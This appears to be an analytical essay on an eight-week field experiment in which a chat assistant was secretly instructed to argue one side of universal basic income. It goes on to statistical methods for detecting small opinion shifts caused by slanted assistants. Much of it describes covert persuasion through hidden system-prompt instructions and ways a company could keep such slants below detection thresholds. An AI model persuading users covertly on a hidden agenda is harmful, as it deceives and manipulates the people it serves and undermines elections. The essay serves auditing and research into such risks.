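People in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about eight a week each. UBI came up in roughly 3.4% of these conversations, and it never came up for 40% of the group. Even when it did, the assistant did not always argue its assigned side. It often conceded the benefits of UBI before expressing doubts about it, and by the time the final survey opened, it had argued its assigned side to only 44% of the group.

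A shortage of opportunities to raise UBI explains only part of this. An automated classifier counted about 18 conversations per participant in which something the participant wrote could have led the assistant to bring it up. In the covert group, the assistant did so in 11% of these. A company that cared less about making the assistant sound natural could probably have delivered several times as many arguments to the same people.

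Adjusting for low exposure doubles the effect, but the resulting complier effect of 0.068 SD is still less than a fifth of the overt effect. So the people who heard the argument were not persuaded much either, at least by the time of the survey.

Timing probably matters as well. Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect minutes after the chat, whereas someone in the covert group might have last heard about UBI in August. The complier effect was 0.14 SD among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.087 SD among those who had one in the seven days before it. This is consistent with the effect of a passing remark fading within days. But the researchers thought of this analysis after seeing the results, and people who talk about the economy just before a survey may be easier to influence on that subject for other reasons.

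At face value, adjusting for exposure raises the estimate from 0.034 to 0.068 SD, and also adjusting for timing raises it to 0.14 SD. The length of the arguments could explain much of the remaining gap, which is a factor of about two and a half. A sentence or two in an answer about household budgets is a much weaker message than a whole conversation about UBI.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether the effect was larger among people exposed to more persuasion. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of the covert group with the most predicted opportunities later had 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, yet the effect on their views was no larger. The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the extra conversations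 did not persuade. If every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and this sample could easily miss such a difference.

The direction of the argument may have mattered more. The covert assistant moved opponents of UBI toward it by 0.057 SD and supporters away from it by 0.022 SD. The overt chat moved supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD, so supporters were not harder to persuade in general. A more likely explanation is that arguments for UBI fit more easily into ordinary conversation. People whose assistant favored UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose assistant opposed it, and the arguments in favor were blunter. This comparison was also unplanned, but it suggests that some positions are easier to slip into everyday answers than others.

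### The social-media pilot

Velez and colleagues use two other experiments to argue that neither the hidden instruction nor the models were too weak to persuade. In one, they paid 1,000 people from an online panel to have a single chat about UBI or an unrelated topic. DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, moved views on UBI by 0.56 SD, and Claude Sonnet 5, its optional advanced model, moved them by 0.82 SD. They also cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people and found those in the Claude family the most persuasive. Claude's results matter less here than that suggests, because only 28% of participants ever switched to the advanced model during the eight weeks, but DeepSeek was clearly persuasive enough to support the argument.

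In the other experiment, the social-media pilot, Velez and colleagues tested all 4,423 enrolled people on the platform in late July. The assistant that argued that social media benefits mental health moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced assistant. The effect was 0.101 SD three weeks later, then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 SD and no longer detectable.

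Velez and colleagues compare the pilot to their overt chat because they had steered people to the topic in the pilot. But the pilot's assistant was told not to reveal which side it favored, so its persuasion was also covert, and it had about five times the effect of the UBI instruction. Secrecy therefore cannot be the main reason the eight-week effect was so small. The pilot also resembles a realistic danger more closely than the UBI test does, because a company that wanted to shift opinion on a subject might not raise it and could instead slant the answers to people who ask.

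The pilot is less informative about whether the UBI instruction was strong enough, because the researchers gave the pilot's assistant a much more forceful instruction, to leave out harms and guide web searches toward favorable sources. Most of the movement came from two of the five questions, on whether heavy use harms young people and whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. The researchers did not preregister the pilot. They also had no group with an uninstructed assistant, so part of the difference could come from the balanced answers making people more worried.

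### What users noticed

Users of the covertly persuading assistant rated it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the unmodified assistant rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.113 SD in each case, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues infer that covert persuasion hurts a company's business, and that an assistant that argued harder would hurt it more.

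To test the second part of this, they took 437 messages that had led the covert assistant to raise UBI and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the overt replies 0.41 SD lower on average than the original covert ones. The gap was 0.76 SD when the overt reply brought up UBI.

The evidence that covert persuasion would hurt a company commercially is weaker. After correction for the number of questions asked, the four differences in ratings have p-values of 0.049, just under the usual threshold. Trust in the platform did not fall, and the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else. That does not prove they were content, because they earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations. A drop of 0.14 points is equivalent to one person in seven lowering their answer by one step, which a company might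 not notice or might blame on something else.

### Which way the limits of the design cut

The payments to participants and the changes made partway through the experiment probably made the covert effect larger than it would be in ordinary life. The payments kept people talking to the assistant, although some of those conversations may have been perfunctory. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added a news story and suggested topics, all about economics or money, which nearly doubled exposure in three weeks. They calculate that this increase would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. The additions did not favor either group, but they created openings to mention UBI that would not have arisen by themselves. They also came shortly before the final survey, so any effect had little time to fade.

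The choice of UBI also helped the persuaders, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarized issues or in a prominent election. They are probably right that views on abortion are harder to move. Immigration also came up in only 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. A company could get around this by tilting answers to the left or right on every subject. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would give auditors more chances to catch it. That is a good reason to run audits, but the experiment did not measure how far a broad slant would move people.

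Other features of the test probably made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The assistant could raise UBI only once per conversation, and only briefly. Velez and colleagues answer that anyone who wants to stay hidden must show similar restraint, since people notice when a chatbot doesn't, as they did when Grok ranted about South Africa for a day. But they had to guess how much users would tolerate, and the mild reaction suggests users would have tolerated more.

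The test also used no persuasion training, which companies could easily add. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the large British study with 19 models, reports that persuasion training made models up to 51% more persuasive. A gain of that size would raise the covert effect from 0.034 SD to about 0.05 SD, so training alone would not close the gap.

The consent form also told participants that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. This could have made them harder to persuade, as warnings did in two other experiments. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by 48%, and adding which side the chatbot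 would argue made no significant difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found a 28% reduction in persuasion when they told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The people they warned wrote more and argued back more, which is hard to do when people don't notice that the chatbot is making an argument.

If the consent form reduced persuasion as much as Orchinik and Rand's warning did, the covert effect without the form would have been about 0.065 SD. The form probably reduced it less, since people had read it weeks earlier, whereas Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before the conversation. People in the overt chat had signed the same form and still moved by 0.36 SD.

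For the main result, Velez and colleagues compared the covert group with the other two groups combined, as they had registered. They departed from their plan only by also pooling those groups in the weekly surveys, where they had said they would use just the 1,106 people in the pure control group. Pooling is harmless here because the two groups used the same assistant until the chat in the final survey, and their views on UBI differed by only 0.009 SD. It makes the estimates more precise without biasing them in either direction, and the weekly comparisons as originally planned also show no detectable effect.

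A more serious loss is the second final survey, due four weeks after the first, which Velez and colleagues understandably canceled because the covert effect was so small. Without it, they never learned how long the overt effect lasted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of one conversation remained a month later. At that rate, the overt effect of 0.36 SD would have shrunk to 0.13 to 0.15 SD, or about four times the covert effect instead of ten. The covert effect would also have faded once the instruction was removed, but a company would have no reason to remove it.

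### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. They are right on the narrow point that the effect of an assigned argument should not be multiplied by the number of people who use ChatGPT.

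*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from a survey experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue one side, voters' attitudes moved by more than 10 points. When they gave it no such instruction, they found no effect and could rule out any shift as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. The question is not settled, because the six-model experiment by Hewitt and colleagues did find that uninstructed models shift views. In both studies, though, the effect was smaller than when researchers tell a model to persuade.

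*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), written shortly before the eight-week results appeared, argues that there was hardly any AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterms. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, 1.7% replied. The polling gap is weak evidence because many other things affect elections. The low reply rate is stronger evidence, but it measures how people respond to unwanted messages from strangers. People who open an assistant have already chosen to talk to it, so its maker doesn't need to get their attention before trying to persuade them.

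An AI company could also do this more cheaply than a campaign. Simon cites an estimate that a campaign using chatbots would pay between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people. An AI company would pay nothing extra to reach its own users or to add a paragraph to the system prompt. Velez and colleagues compare their covert effect to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favorably people view a candidate. That effect is also small, but campaigns still buy the advertisements. On the $1,500 question, their best estimate is a shift of one percentage point. Among 100 million users that would be a million people, though the interval runs from a shift in the opposite direction to a shift of nearly four million people. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

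## How many users it takes to detect a small shift

The number of users a belief experiment needs depends mostly on the smallest shift researchers want to detect, and elections are a useful guide for choosing it. Suppose 40% of a state's voters use the same assistant, and it moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other. Then 0.4% of all votes move, and the margin changes by 0.8 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If five million people vote, 20,000 switch and the margin changes by 40,000 votes.

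By the same calculation, the assistant could turn a half-point lead into a tie by moving just over 0.6% of its users. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, so the result would have reversed if 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore. Even a tiny shift could decide some election, so researchers have to use judgment to choose the smallest shift a test should detect. DiGiuseppe and Robison, who designed their experiment on warnings to detect an effect of 0.15 SD, admit that they have "no scientific justification for this number." For elections, one point among an assistant's users seems a reasonable cutoff, since a shift of that size would change the winner in some close races and no user would notice it.

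That one point is an average over everyone who uses the assistant, including people who never discuss politics with it.

### How often politics comes up

Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the source of the usage figures that Velez and colleagues cite. It found that 0.51% of American Claude conversations were about elections or voting and 5.75% were about politics more broadly. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

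These shares depend heavily on how the category is defined. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May 2026, uses a narrower category than the 5.75% figure does and puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

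The shares also depend on the date. The same analysis estimates that holding a primary in May raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. The general election had a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures.

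For a belief experiment, the share of people who discuss the topic matters more than the share of conversations about it. If everyone had 30 conversations a month, and each had a 0.51% chance of being about the election, 14% of people would have at least one such conversation. The real share would be lower, because some people talk about politics often and others never do. In the eight-week experiment, for example, people in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and UBI came up in 3.4% of them. If those mentions had been spread randomly across the group, about 89% of people would have encountered one, but only 60% did.

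### The sample-size formula

An estimate from a sample differs from the true value by chance, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. The standard error of the difference between the averages of two groups with *n* people each is √(2/*n*), measured in SDs. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there were no true effect, chance would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time.

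Suppose the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Chance will push half of the estimates below the threshold, so the test will find the effect only half the time. The chance that a test detects an effect of a given size, if it exists, is called its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach 80%, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in total, the figure that Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, also use. So the effect *d*, in SDs, must equal 2.8 × √(2/*n*). Solving for *n* gives the number of people needed in each group:

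*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96, for significance, and *z*₂ is 0.84, for power. The formula also works for yes/no questions. When opinion is evenly divided, one SD is 50 percentage points, so a one-point shift is 0.02 SD.

| True effect | People needed in each group | An effect of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 122 | The overt chat about UBI |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | Eight weeks of covert persuasion |
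| 0.02 SD (1 point on a yes/no question) | 39,000 | The hypothetical election above |
| 0.01 SD (0.5 points) | 157,000 | Half of that shift |
| 0.002 SD (0.1 points) | 3.9 million | A tenth of that shift |

The formula squares the effect, so an effect one-tenth as large requires 100 times as many people. Survey experiments can be fairly small when they look for larger effects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested whether disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive, planned for an effect of 0.20 SD and 1,500 participants. DiGiuseppe and Robison planned for 500 people per group. To detect 0.034 SD with the same design, they would have needed about 9,700 per group.

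The figure of 15.7 depends on what researchers are testing. If they know which way the assistant leans, they can use a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer people. Researchers checking an ordinary update don't know which issue it might affect. If they ask about 20 issues and raise the threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, they need nearly twice as many people. Adjusting for each person's views before the experiment can reduce the number of people needed severalfold.

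The table counts people who answer the survey, and most app users ignore surveys. If one user in 100 answered, a company would need 3.9 million users in each group to detect a one-point shift. To detect a shift of a tenth of a point, it would need 390 million in each, and few if any assistants have enough users for that.

### How unexposed users dilute the effect

Most users in a test of everyday use will never see the slanted answers. If a share *p* of the group sees them and shifts by *d* on average, and the rest don't shift, the group's average shifts by *p* × *d*. The number of people needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/*p*². The test needs four times as many people if half the group sees the slanted answers, and 100 times as many if a tenth does.

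In the eight-week experiment, the complier effect was 0.068 SD. If everyone in a variant group heard the argument and moved by that much, 3,400 people per group would be enough to detect the shift. If only about half heard it, as in the experiment, the test would need 13,600 per group. If a company slanted only its answers about one Senate race, and a tenth of its users asked about that race, the test would need 340,000 per group. If one user in 100 asked, it would need 34 million.

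Dilution makes the timing of a test important. The share of Claude conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as in late September. If the share of users who discussed the election rose as much, a test run only on Election Day would need about a hundredth as many people as one run only on a day in late September. But a company that wanted to influence the election would probably start earlier, when more people are undecided and many mail voters have not yet voted.

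A strong effect on a few people is also much easier to miss than a weak effect on many. Suppose an assistant moved one user in 200 by a full SD, perhaps because those users had long discussions with it about immigration. The average effect would be 0.005 SD, and a test would need about 630,000 people per group to detect it. Surveying only the users who had those discussions could reveal the change with far fewer people, but researchers would have to identify comparable users in the other group.

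### What the eight-week experiment could detect

A test's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For a two-sided test with 80% power, it equals 2.8 standard errors. In the eight-week experiment, the standard error for views on UBI was 0.018 SD, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.05 SD, or 0.045 SD with the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues registered. That is a small effect to detect with 2,566 people. They achieved this precision by adjusting for each participant's earlier answers, which cut the standard error roughly in half.

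It is still larger than the effect they found. If the true effect was exactly 0.034 SD, their one-sided test had about 60% power, so about four in ten such experiments would have missed it. The seven weekly surveys used a single question and had similar standard errors, so their null results are not surprising and are only weak evidence that covert persuasion had no effect until the end.

The experiment was much less sensitive to changes in votes. Velez and colleagues treated the $1,500 question as a hypothetical ballot measure, counting neutral answers as votes against. The standard error was 1.36 points, so the minimum detectable effect was 3.8 points. If the assistant had changed the votes of 1% of its users, the test would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

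The interval for that question extends up to 3.7 points. If 40% of voters used an assistant with an effect that large, 1.5% of votes would switch and the margin would change by about three points, enough to reverse the result in many competitive states. The experiment therefore makes a large covert effect on opinion unlikely, but it cannot rule out one that would matter in an election.

Velez and colleagues would have needed some 37,000 participants, about 14.5 times as many as they had, to detect a one-point shift on the $1,500 question. They emailed nearly five million registered voters to get 2,566 final answers. At the same rate, they would have had to email 72 million. An academic team can't realistically do that, but a company with 100 million users could recruit enough participants by inviting a small fraction of them.

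### Why significant results from weak tests exaggerate

A test with low power usually misses the effect. When it does detect the effect, the estimate tends to be too large, because only an overestimate can reach the threshold for statistical significance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose researchers study covert persuasion in everyday use with 122 people per group. They assume an effect of 0.36 SD because survey experiments find effects of that size. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, their power is about 6%. With so few people, an estimate has to reach 0.25 SD to be significant. The significant estimates would average about 0.30 SD, nine times the true effect, and more than one in five would point in the wrong direction. The researchers could easily be misled, because 0.30 SD is close to what they expected. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026)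 cites similar figures for another study with 6% power, in which significant results would be 9.7 times too large on average and 24% would have the wrong sign.

Gelman and Carlin illustrate the problem with a published study of 2,972 Americans, about as many people as took part in the eight-week experiment. The study reported that 56% of the firstborn children of very attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The eight-point difference was significant (p = 0.015). But research on the sex ratio at birth rarely finds differences of more than a point or two, even between groups living in very different conditions. The standard error was 3.3 points, so a difference had to be at least 6.5 points to be significant. If the true difference was one point, a significant result would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

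With more statistical power, significant results exaggerate the effect less and are less likely to have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin calculate that at 80% power, significant results exaggerate the effect by only 12% on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem below 10%.

An exaggerated result can also lead researchers to make the next study too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* gives the example of a drug that seems to reduce the rate of bad outcomes by 35% in a small trial but actually reduces it by 8%. Researchers who believe the first figure plan a second trial with only 500 patients. It finds no effect, and people conclude that the result failed to replicate, when the first estimate was too high. Gelman and Carlin recommend taking the assumed effect from outside evidence,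 such as a literature review, instead of from a study's own result or a small pilot. They also warn against planning for the smallest effect that would be important, since the true effect may be even smaller.

The eight-week estimate of 0.034 SD doesn't need to be lowered to correct for this kind of exaggeration, even though it was barely significant. With a standard error of 0.018 SD, an estimate had to reach about 0.03 SD to be significant in a one-sided test. If the true effect were 0.02 SD, about 30% of such experiments would be significant, and the significant estimates would average 0.041 SD. But this exaggeration arises when people report or believe only the significant results. Velez and colleagues registered their main test in advance and titled their paper "little effect," which would have suited a null result just as well. Still, the interval from 0.000 to 0.069 SD is a better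 summary of what they learned than the estimate alone.

Some disagree that researchers should calculate exaggeration for their own studies. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman has said these calculations have mainly "rhetorical value" and that he would not use them in practice, although his article with Carlin recommends doing them both before and after collecting data. The calculations depend on a guess about the true effect, so a skeptic can make almost any result look exaggerated by guessing low. That is a good reason not to use the calculated exaggeration to correct a result, but it doesn't make a significant result from a tiny study any more believable.

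### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Advertisers have been trying to measure small effects on large populations for much longer than AI researchers. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analyzes 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms showed online ads to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people. The companies recorded what people bought or whether they opened an account, so they didn't need a survey.

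Lewis and Rao describe a representative retail campaign that cost 14 cents per person. To earn a return of 25%, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person, or 5% of the $7 that people spent on average over the two weeks. But most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so sales had an SD of $75. The 35-cent increase was 0.0047 SD, about a seventh of the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. An experiment with two million people, split evenly between the groups, would very probably detect an effect of this size, but one with 200,000 people would miss it 74% of the time.

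Many of the real experiments were too small even for easy questions. In nine of the 25, an ad that earned back its cost would probably have looked no different from one that did nothing. Only three could reliably distinguish a return of 50% from breaking even. To distinguish a return of 10% from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger. In the published version, Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, report that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide, and that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks. (One person observed for one week is a person-week.)

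Technology companies still run tests with too few users to detect small shifts in some outcomes. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight tests of changes to websites, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users. The tests had enough power for the outcomes the researchers had planned around, but not for revenue per user or the share of visitors who made a purchase.

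Opinions are easier to measure than sales in one respect, because a five-point scale keeps a few extreme people from swamping the average as big spenders do. But a survey covers only the people who answer it, while a retailer's records cover every customer.

Lewis and Rao also show why researchers can't replace a huge experiment with a large set of ordinary usage data. Suppose an ad costs half a cent per person and each extra sale brings $30 in profit. The ad pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who see the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference is 600 times as large as the ad's effect, and statistical adjustment would have to remove nearly all of it to leave a usable estimate. Comparing the opinions of people who chose Grok with those of people who chose Claude would raise the same problem. The two groups probably differed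 politically by several points before using either chatbot, and no adjustment is precise enough to isolate a one-point shift from that difference.

### Can an effect too small to measure matter?

A shift too small to detect can still matter, at least commercially. An ad that wins one buyer in 6,000 is worth running even if no affordable experiment could detect its effect. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* makes a similar argument about politics. Facebook executives used to point out that political content was only about 6% of what people saw in their feeds, but many people thought that a small part of something used by billions could still shape elections. Half a percent of all conversations with AI is also a large number, and a user may remember a conversation about how to vote for longer than one about buying furniture.

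Velez and colleagues are less worried, arguing that the people who start political conversations are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are the hardest to change. This is plausible for a presidential race but less convincing for the judicial races and ballot measures that people most often ask Claude to help them decide. Even engaged voters may know nothing about the candidates for county judge.

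Small contests are also the hardest to test. In a county with 20,000 voters, 8,000 of whom use the same assistant, an experiment could reliably detect only a shift of about three points or more by the simple formula, even if all 8,000 users took part and answered the survey. A two-point shift among users would change the margin by 1.6 points and would probably go undetected. Researchers could combine hundreds of such counties, but only if they knew what the slant had in common across them, such as always favoring the incumbent.

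A small shift caused by an assistant is more of a concern than one caused by rain on polling day or a headline in the local paper, even though most of those effects can't be measured either. A change to one system prompt can push every user in the same direction for as long as the company leaves it in place, whereas rain doesn't favor the same party everywhere and rival newspapers partly offset each other. But an effect that researchers can't detect may also be zero or run in the opposite direction, so we shouldn't assume that an assistant has swung an election just because it could have.

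The company would also have trouble measuring the effect, which makes it hard to improve a slant by trial and error. But a company that wanted to help a candidate might still slant its answers without finding out how many votes it had moved, just as firms keep advertising despite how little they can learn about what works. Lewis and Rao partly attribute the vastly different amounts that similar firms in the same industry spend on advertising to this difficulty. The company would only need to check that its answers were slanted. Outsiders can check that too, and the number of conversations they need doesn't depend on how many people change their minds.

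## Getting more precision from the same users

Much of the noise in a belief experiment comes from pre-existing differences between participants. Random assignment rarely splits supporters and opponents of a carbon tax exactly evenly between groups, and the imbalance can easily be larger than the assistant's effect. Researchers who know something about each participant beforehand can remove much of this noise without recruiting more people.

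### Adjusting for earlier answers

Suppose the group with a slanted assistant happens to start out 0.03 SD more favorable to UBI than the control group. Most of that gap will probably still be there at the end, so researchers can subtract it:

adjusted difference = final difference − θ × difference before assignment

Here θ is the slope of the line that best predicts people's later answers from their earlier ones. If it is 0.9, researchers subtract 0.027 SD. Chance assigned the groups, so the earlier gap is zero on average, and subtracting it reduces the error without biasing the estimate. Technology companies call the method CUPED, for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data." *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the value of θ that removes the most noise, which leaves

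adjusted variance = unadjusted variance × (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in final answers that the earlier data predict. With a single earlier measure, it is the square of that measure's correlation with the final answers. Adjusting for the earlier data reduces the variance by this share, and the number of people a test needs falls in proportion. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the required sample by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

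The eight-week test shows how much adjustment can help. The final survey had 1,154 people from the covert group and 1,412 from the other two groups (898 and 514). If the UBI index had an SD of 1, the unadjusted standard error would have been √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412), or 0.0397. Velez and colleagues reported 0.018. The adjustment therefore cut the variance to (0.018/0.0397)² = 0.21, or about a fifth, of its unadjusted value. Without it, the same precision would have required roughly 12,500 people instead of 2,566.

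This is approximate, because the index did not have an SD of 1. The researchers averaged three standardized questions and did not rescale the result, which narrowed the spread. If the questions had an average correlation of 0.7, the variance fell to about a quarter instead. The researchers also reversed the scores of people whose assistant argued against UBI, so a higher score always meant agreeing with the assistant. Supporters and opponents then both tended to start with low scores, which narrowed the spread further. Part of the gain therefore came from this reversal, which also relied on people's earlier views. The researchers analyzed the social-media pilot without adjustment, and its standard error was 0.037 with 2,922 people.

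Adjusting for users' past behavior adds little precision when that behavior predicts the outcome poorly, and it isn't possible for new users of an assistant, who have no history. *When Less Is More* (Johnson, Lewis and Reiley, 2017) measured how a retailer's online ads affected purchases by 3 million Yahoo users. Adjusting for two years of each customer's purchase history and other data made the estimate only 5% more precise, about the same gain as adding 10% more users.

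Adjusting for too many variables can also shrink the estimated effect. According to a formula in *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (2024), adjusting for *k* variables in a sample of *N* people multiplies the estimate by about 1 − *k*/*N*. The reduction is negligible for the 12 variables in the eight-week test, but with 50 variables and 200 people it would be about a quarter. A model with many variables can also appear to remove more noise than it does, because it partly fits chance patterns in the data. Pankratev and Arora (2026), in *CUPED on Steroids*, avoid this by predicting each part of the data with a model fitted to the other parts.

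*Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2020) concluded from six studies that asking people's opinions beforehand does not bias the results. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* reran six classic experiments with 13,163 participants and also favors asking beforehand in most cases. Some researchers worry that people who have just stated an opinion will stick to it to seem consistent, but this risk should be even smaller when weeks separate the two surveys.

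### Blocking before assignment

Velez and colleagues randomized within blocks of similar people, which uses the same earlier data before assignment instead of afterward. Differences between blocks no longer add noise, so the variance is again multiplied by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation that lies between blocks. Blocking adds little to adjustment in a test with thousands of people, since both remove the same imbalance, but it matters more in small tests.

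Blocking guarantees balance only on the characteristics researchers sort by. Velez and colleagues did not sort by how often people used AI, and the covert group used it more than the control group (3.46 against 3.31 on a five-point scale, p = 0.02 across the three groups). They compared 20 characteristics, so chance would produce about one gap of this kind. Adjusting for AI use changed the estimate from 0.034 to 0.035 SD. A company that assigns users as they sign up can't sort them all first, so it has to rely mostly on adjustment.

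### More questions and more surveys

People misread questions, or hesitate between "agree" and "strongly agree" and pick one. If these errors are independent, averaging *k* questions about the same attitude divides the variance they cause by *k*. Suppose half of the variation in answers to one question is error, and people's real views would barely change over the course of a test. The number of people needed is then:

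| Survey design | People needed, relative to one question asked once |
|---|---|
| One question, asked only at the end | 100% |
| Three questions, asked only at the end | 67% |
| One question, asked before and after | 75% |
| Three questions, asked before and after | 29% |

The last design saves more than you would expect from the other two, because a less noisy earlier measure also predicts the final measure better. For this reason, *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends combining online surveys with earlier measurement, several questions per attitude and, where possible, a placebo for the control group.

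In the social-media pilot, answers to the five questions moved by 0.11 SD on average, but the index that combined them moved by 0.17 SD because averaging the answers narrowed the spread of scores. Including questions that the assistant's arguments don't address can cancel this benefit. Researchers have to choose the questions in advance, since dropping those whose answers didn't move would make almost any effect look larger.

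Repeating the final survey also reduces noise. If *r* is the correlation between one survey and the next, after adjusting for earlier views, averaging *m* surveys multiplies the variance by (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*. Four surveys cut it by about half when *r* is 0.3, but by less than a tenth when *r* is 0.9. The economist Chris Blattman, in *The new must-read paper for field experimenters*, quotes a paper that recommends several follow-ups for erratic outcomes such as business profits. In a test of slow persuasion, though, averaging mixes early weeks with late ones. Much of the covert group's exposure to UBI came late, so averaging all the weekly surveys would have diluted any effect. Velez and colleagues instead took six measures of UBI views before the treatment and adjusted for them.

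### Leaving out users whose answers could not have differed

Someone who asks only for recipes gets much the same answers whether or not the assistant has a hidden instruction about UBI, so including such people in the comparison only adds noise. If researchers can identify the users whose experience could have differed, they can estimate the effect on those users alone and multiply it by their share of all users, *p*, to get the effect on everyone. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021) report in *Zero to Hero* that this cuts the variance by a factor of roughly 1/*p*, or about 20 when *p* is 5%.

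The number of users needed then grows with 1/*p* instead of 1/*p*². If a tenth of users asked about the Senate race on which the company slanted its answers, a test would need 34,000 people per group instead of 340,000. If one in 100 asked, the test would need 340,000 per group instead of 34 million.

The matching people in the control group are hard to find because they never received a slanted answer. Advertising researchers solve this by recording when a control user would have seen the ad. Johnson, Lewis and Reiley showed the control group a different ad in its place, which let them discard the half of the sales data that the retailer's ads could not have affected. Their estimate became 31% more precise, as if they had studied 5.3 million users.

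Replacement ads fail when the advertising system learns who clicks on what. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes a hypothetical test in which one group sees ads for Louboutin shoes and the other sees ads for a sea turtle charity. The system learns to show the shoes to people who like fashion and the turtles to people who like nature, so the two audiences are no longer comparable. The paper's method instead lets the control group see its usual ads. For users in both groups, the system simulates the auction for each ad slot with the shoe ad included, and records when the shoe ad would have won. In a trial with a sporting-goods retailer, 99.9% of the treated users whom the simulation flagged saw the retailer's ad, and the simulation missed only 3.2% of the treated users who saw it.

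### Replaying messages under the other variant

For a chatbot, the equivalent is to send each user's message to both variants, show the user only the reply from the assigned one, and check whether the two replies differ on the issue. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha, 2024) describes a similar method for testing how Amazon ranks product photos. The system works out how the other model would have ordered the photos and records where the two orders differ. Doing this for billions of page views takes a lot of computation, so the researchers checked only a random sample. Sampling introduces a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. Their standard error fell by 36%, about as much as it would with two and a half times as much data.

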